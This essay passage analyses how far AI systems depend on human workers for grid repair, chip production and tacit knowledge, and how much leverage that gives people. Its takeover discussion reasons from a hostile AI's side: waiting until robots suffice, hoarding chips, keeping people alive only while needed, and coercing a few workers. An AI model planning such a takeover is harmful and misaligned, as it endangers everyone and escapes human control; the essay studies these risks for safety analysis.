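In Cotra's terms, this site lies between adequacy, where machines can produce something alone, and supremacy, where removing the people would raise output. People can keep their jobs throughout that range, so it may be hard to tell when technical dependence has ended. Cotra expects a period when many robots are working, a few people still do scattered tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. In her Planned Obsolescence essay on the thresholds, she predicts that adequacy in AI research will be easy to miss, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. A utility has even less reason to remove its crews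 to test whether robots can do the work alone.

The price of a robot repair can also include human work that is easy to overlook. In the earlier example of a robot that cost $12.50 an hour, $4 went to a human supervisor, part of the $3 for upkeep went to human repairers, and people had built the robot. An operator that lost only its own staff could still buy this work from others. If people disappeared everywhere, robots would have to do it too. A site can therefore depend on its own technicians only economically while depending technically on people in a factory on another continent.

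### Machines that nobody built

Even if robots could do every job, firms wouldn't build enough of them to replace people if people were cheaper. A sudden loss of people would then leave most of the work undone. This is the best reply to the claim that economic dependence is harmless to AI systems, and Cotra acknowledges the problem in her definition of self-sufficient AI.

Suppose robots cover 20% of the repair hours a grid needs when its human crews disappear. Full coverage requires five times as many robots, or about 2.3 doublings of the fleet. If the fleet doubles every year, that takes 2.3 years, by which time the backlog has reached about 14 months' worth of normal repairs. If the fleet doubles every six months, the backlog peaks at seven months' worth.

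Those figures assume that other robots already run the robot factories. By the rough estimate in the previous section, building one robot takes 3,300 hours of robot work. If each repair robot works 6,000 hours a year and has to build one new robot a year, it has 45% of its hours left for repairs. The fleet would then start by covering 9% of the repairs instead of 20%, and the backlog would reach about 22 months' worth of repairs.

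Whether the grid could survive such a backlog depends on which repairs the robots skip. The North Hyde transformer ran for more than six years after an oil sample that should have led to it being declared unfit for use, while the batteries at Hillsboro began to fail within minutes. Robots could fix the urgent faults first. They could also abandon much of the network, because nobody would be left to use power in homes, shops and offices. If the AI systems and their factories needed only a fifth of the grid, robots that covered 20% of the hours might be enough, provided they were in the right places and had the right skills.

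General-purpose robots could also be moved to repair work from other jobs. A humanoid that had been stacking shelves, for example, could be sent to a substation once the shop had no customers left. The supply of potential repair robots therefore includes the whole fleet, not just the robots that already do repairs. This hardly helps at present, since manufacturers have shipped only tens of thousands of humanoids and few do industrial work. If there were a hundred million humanoids in warehouses and homes, fixing a shortage of repair robots would mean transporting and training some of them.

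Some owners might buy spare robots as insurance. A $50,000 robot that lasts ten years in storage costs about $5,000 a year, so it is worth buying if it prevents a 1% yearly risk of losing more than $500,000. An operator could easily lose that much in a strike or epidemic.

Cotra's main answer is that firms will have raced to automate long before any emergency. She adds that if suppliers lag behind, AI companies can buy them or do the work themselves. Her argument is convincing for chip factories, where demand already exceeds supply, but much less so for an old rural substation whose owner calls a technician twice a year. The jobs still left to people would therefore probably be in the oldest parts of the grid, and how much that mattered would depend on whether newer sites could run without those parts.

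The missing-machines argument is also about a sudden loss. The lack of machines would protect people much better from an AI that acts rashly than from one that can wait, since a patient AI could encourage owners to buy spare robots, then act only when there were enough.

### What only the engineers know

Building more robots doesn't give them the knowledge to do the work. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and find it hard to write down.

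American rules for nuclear power suggest that such local knowledge is real. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, a licensed reactor operator who moves to another plant needs a new license. Operators of other power plants also usually need several years of on-site training.

Cotra replies to Lee that firms will train AI systems on what the Taiwanese engineers do, because automating that work is profitable. She adds that AI systems may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error.

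Her first answer depends on profit, so it is weakest in the cases that best support Lee's argument about markets. A firm has good reason to record the expertise of a TSMC engineer, but much less reason to record the expertise of someone who makes an obscure valve for a supplier's supplier. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, raised this problem with upstream components, and Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would handle them.

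The second answer, trial and error, doesn't require a record of the work, but it takes time. A wafer spends around three months in an advanced chip factory, so an AI that learned only from finished chips would get about four rounds of trials a year. Testing many settings in each round and taking measurements along the way should make learning much faster. Trial and error is less suited to rare faults, because the next chance to practice may be years away and a mistake may destroy the equipment.

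Machines are still likely to take over the knowledge these jobs require before the physical work, as the HardwareDx system already has with diagnosis. If Lee is right that AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them, the AI would need the knowledge to do the jobs by then, and the cameras would have recorded people doing them. After that, people would contribute mainly manual work and their presence at the site.

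### Would an AI doom itself by killing everyone?

In an essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger combines these kinds of dependence to argue that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself. He adds that good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have fully capable hands but can't maintain an electrical transformer without learning how. An AI that killed everyone before testing the necessary skills would be risking its own future.

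The gamble could be a bad one. If survival required 20 separate jobs that the AI had never tried, and it had a 95% chance of succeeding at each, it would have a 36% chance of succeeding at all of them. But Cotra's point about trial and error matters here, because a first failure is fatal only if there is no time to try again.

Heninger's argument rests on several premises, and automation would remove most of them:

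| Premise | What would end it |
|---|---|
| People run the grid and make its spare parts | Enough installed robots, and factories that robots can run |
| Chips wear out in five to seven years, and people make the new ones | Automated chip production (a stockpile would only buy time) |
| Much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads | AI that has recorded it or can quickly relearn it |
| People would notice an AI practicing these skills | Firms giving it the practice openly |
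| An AI would struggle to win over everyone it needs | A large fall in the number of people it needs |
| The AI has long-term goals, so it wants to survive | Nothing in automation, since this is about the AI's motives |

Any one of the first three would be enough to doom the AI, so Heninger's conclusion holds until the last of them fails. Their deadlines differ. Parts of the grid could fail within hours or days without people. Chips would last for years, and longer if the AI industry had been growing quickly, because most of them would be new. If every chip lasts six years, half would still work three years after production stops if the number in use had been constant, and 89% would if it had been doubling every year. Power is therefore the more urgent problem for an AI in this position, which could go several years before restarting chip production.

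In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that Heninger had not tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so had missed obvious partial solutions. An AI could, for example, hoard chips, shut down most of its servers to save the rest, or switch to smaller models that need less hardware. These measures would give it more time, but it would still have to learn to make chips eventually.

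An AI could also let people do the work until it no longer needed them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and research organization, Cotra said that AI would probably outdo the best human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. She thought such systems could use human labor to build robots, and that within a year or two the robots might be running and repairing chip factories and gathering the raw materials. She expects this whether or not people still control the AI. Heninger's argument is a reason for an AI to keep people alive during that period, but not afterward.

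### How many people does AI need?

Cotra would like someone to measure how many people AI systems need and to track how that number changes. For now, there are only employment figures for the industries involved.

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Employment 2025* counted 76 million energy jobs worldwide in 2024, including jobs making vehicles and improving the energy efficiency of buildings. Electricity, from generation to grids and storage, accounts for 22.6 million of those jobs, according to coverage of the report in Power Peak Digest, a trade publication.

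American statistics break the trades down further. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 43,700 people in 2025 who operated power plants or directed the flow of electricity, including 5,200 nuclear reactor operators. The BLS's *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers* reports 127,400 line workers in 2024. In *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*, the BLS counts another 530,800 people who maintained or installed industrial machinery in 2023, and it expects automated machinery to create more of these jobs. Installation, maintenance and repair work made up 6.5 million jobs in total in 2024 (BLS, 2025).

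*The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026), by the staffing firm Amtec, puts American employment in chips and other electronic components at 368,400 in March 2026. This figure is a poor guide to how many people the chip industry needs, because most advanced chips come from Asia. Data centers employ far fewer people for each dollar of equipment. If 10,000 sites around the world each had 50 staff, as the one in Ashburn does, they would employ half a million people.

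Adding these numbers up would not give the number of people AI needs. A mechanic at a power station would be counted twice, once in the electricity industry and once in the repair trades. Many of the 22.6 million electricity workers install new solar panels, which matters for growth but not for keeping existing servers on. The IEA leaves out the people who make the steel for a power plant, and no energy count includes the farmers who feed the plant's workers.

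The larger difficulty is that AI shares most of this infrastructure with everyone else. If AI used 2% of the world's electricity, its proportional share of electricity workers would be about 450,000. But a grid can't run with 2% of its staff, because a line that serves one data center needs most of the maintenance it needed when it also served a city. AI might need anywhere from hundreds of thousands to more than 20 million electricity workers, depending on how much of the grid it could do without.

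Cotra's guess that AI now needs tens of millions of people is therefore plausible, especially if the count includes miners, transport workers and the people who produce the workforce's food. But the employment figures can't confirm it, because they don't measure how many workers could leave before AI systems failed.

Cotra and Lee disagree more about how far the number of people needed could fall. Cotra asked whether millions of robots might sustain an AI civilization with only thousands of people. Lee said no, because jobs like mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and connecting fibers in crawl spaces are spread over so many places.

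A simple example supports him. Suppose 100,000 sites each need one hour of human work a day, or 700,000 hours a week in total. That is enough work for 17,500 full-time workers. But if every site needs someone within reach at all hours, covering a week takes more than four people per site, or about 420,000 in total. If one crew member can cover ten neighboring sites, the number falls to 42,000. Keeping the number in the thousands would require robots that could work unattended at most sites, or an AI that could operate without most of the sites.

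The number of people AI still needs matters for safety because a smaller group is easier to control. Cotra says that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, a few who are coerced or willingly take its side could become important in a takeover. A smaller group also weakens Heninger's premise that an AI would struggle to win over everyone it needs.

### Being needed is not the same as having power

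People could remain essential to AI systems and still have little say over them, just as miners are essential to a mine but seldom decide what happens to the ore.

How much workers can demand depends on whether robots could replace them. Suppose a technician costs $40 an hour and a robot would do the same work for $120. If all the technicians bargained together, they could ask for up to $120. If they asked for more, or for a veto over how the owner used AI, the owner could switch to robots for $80 an hour more than the technicians cost now. If no robot could do the work at any price, the technicians could ask for anything up to the value of the whole site.

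If the robots could be built but haven't been, workers have the stronger bargaining position only until the robots arrive. Using that position would also speed up their replacement. American tomato growers, for example, bought harvesting machines when they lost their Mexican workers. A month-long strike might win workers a great deal, but a permanent refusal to work would mostly lead employers to buy robots.

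Individual workers are in an even weaker position. If a site needs 100 technicians and 150 are available, at least 51 must refuse to cause a shortage, and each gives up a wage without knowing whether the others will. Employers can make collective refusal harder by paying some workers more or by hiring people who never meet. Software can also divide a job so finely that no worker sees its purpose. A technician who replaces a faulty server usually can't tell what it was computing, so he may not know there is anything to refuse. An AI that had already taken control might also use threats, in which case workers' usefulness would protect their lives more than their freedom.

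The website RentAHuman is a small, weak example of people taking orders from software. It opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents, programs that act on their own, can hire people for physical errands. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that more than 590,000 people had signed up by March, while a co-founder said about 5,500 jobs had been completed. That is about one job for every 107 people. By early December, the site's homepage advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no figure for completed jobs.

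There were probably also fewer jobs available than it seemed. Becher gives 11,300 active listings, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 public listings on February 20, when the homepage showed 12,049. The homepage figure seems to have been a running total of openings for workers, since one listing can have many openings.

Most of the employers appear to have been people rather than AI. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings collected on May 31, nearly all from RentAHuman. More than half had already been cancelled. Of the 779 that described a real task, the sites labeled 676 as coming from people and only 72 from agents or bots, but nobody had verified the labels. Almost half of the tasks involved physical action, and nearly a third asked workers to prove their identity.

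A reporter for Wired magazine offered his services on the site for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. When he hesitated over a flower delivery, an AI agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

Signing up is free, so the hundreds of thousands of profiles show curiosity more than willingness to work for an AI. Errands like these also require much less skill than repairing a substation. But the surplus of workers shows why unskilled physical labor would give people little leverage, since many others are available if one person turns down a delivery.

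Skilled energy workers are in a much better position. More than half of the roughly 700 firms, unions and educators the IEA surveyed reported critical hiring difficulties. In rich countries, 2.4 energy workers are close to retirement for every one under 25. The IEA also finds that AI has so far done little to reduce the need for people in construction, operations and maintenance.

Scarcity has raised pay for some of these workers. In 2025 wages rose by an average of 3.2% in nuclear power and 3.7% in oil and gas, compared with 0.8% in renewables. Workers told the IEA that they cared most about pay, job security and safety, all of which an employer can grant without giving up any control over AI.

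To have leverage, workers would need scarce skills, coordination and the ability to refuse work, and two of these may not be enough. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. Their skills took years to learn, but federal employees had no legal right to strike, and President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work kept a reduced number of planes flying long enough for the government to train replacements.

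Workers who wanted to restrain AI would also face a coordination problem. A company can shift computing to another country in minutes, which it can't do with a mine, so a strike at one data center would do little unless workers elsewhere joined it. Refusing to work also takes savings, legal protection or some other way to live, which would be harder to secure if AI had already lowered wages or its owners controlled the supply of food and housing.

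Where people work matters too. Staff at a data center can stop maintaining its servers without harming anyone outside except the site's customers. Grid workers could do far more damage to AI systems, but letting the grid fail would also cut off power to hospitals, water pumps and their own homes.
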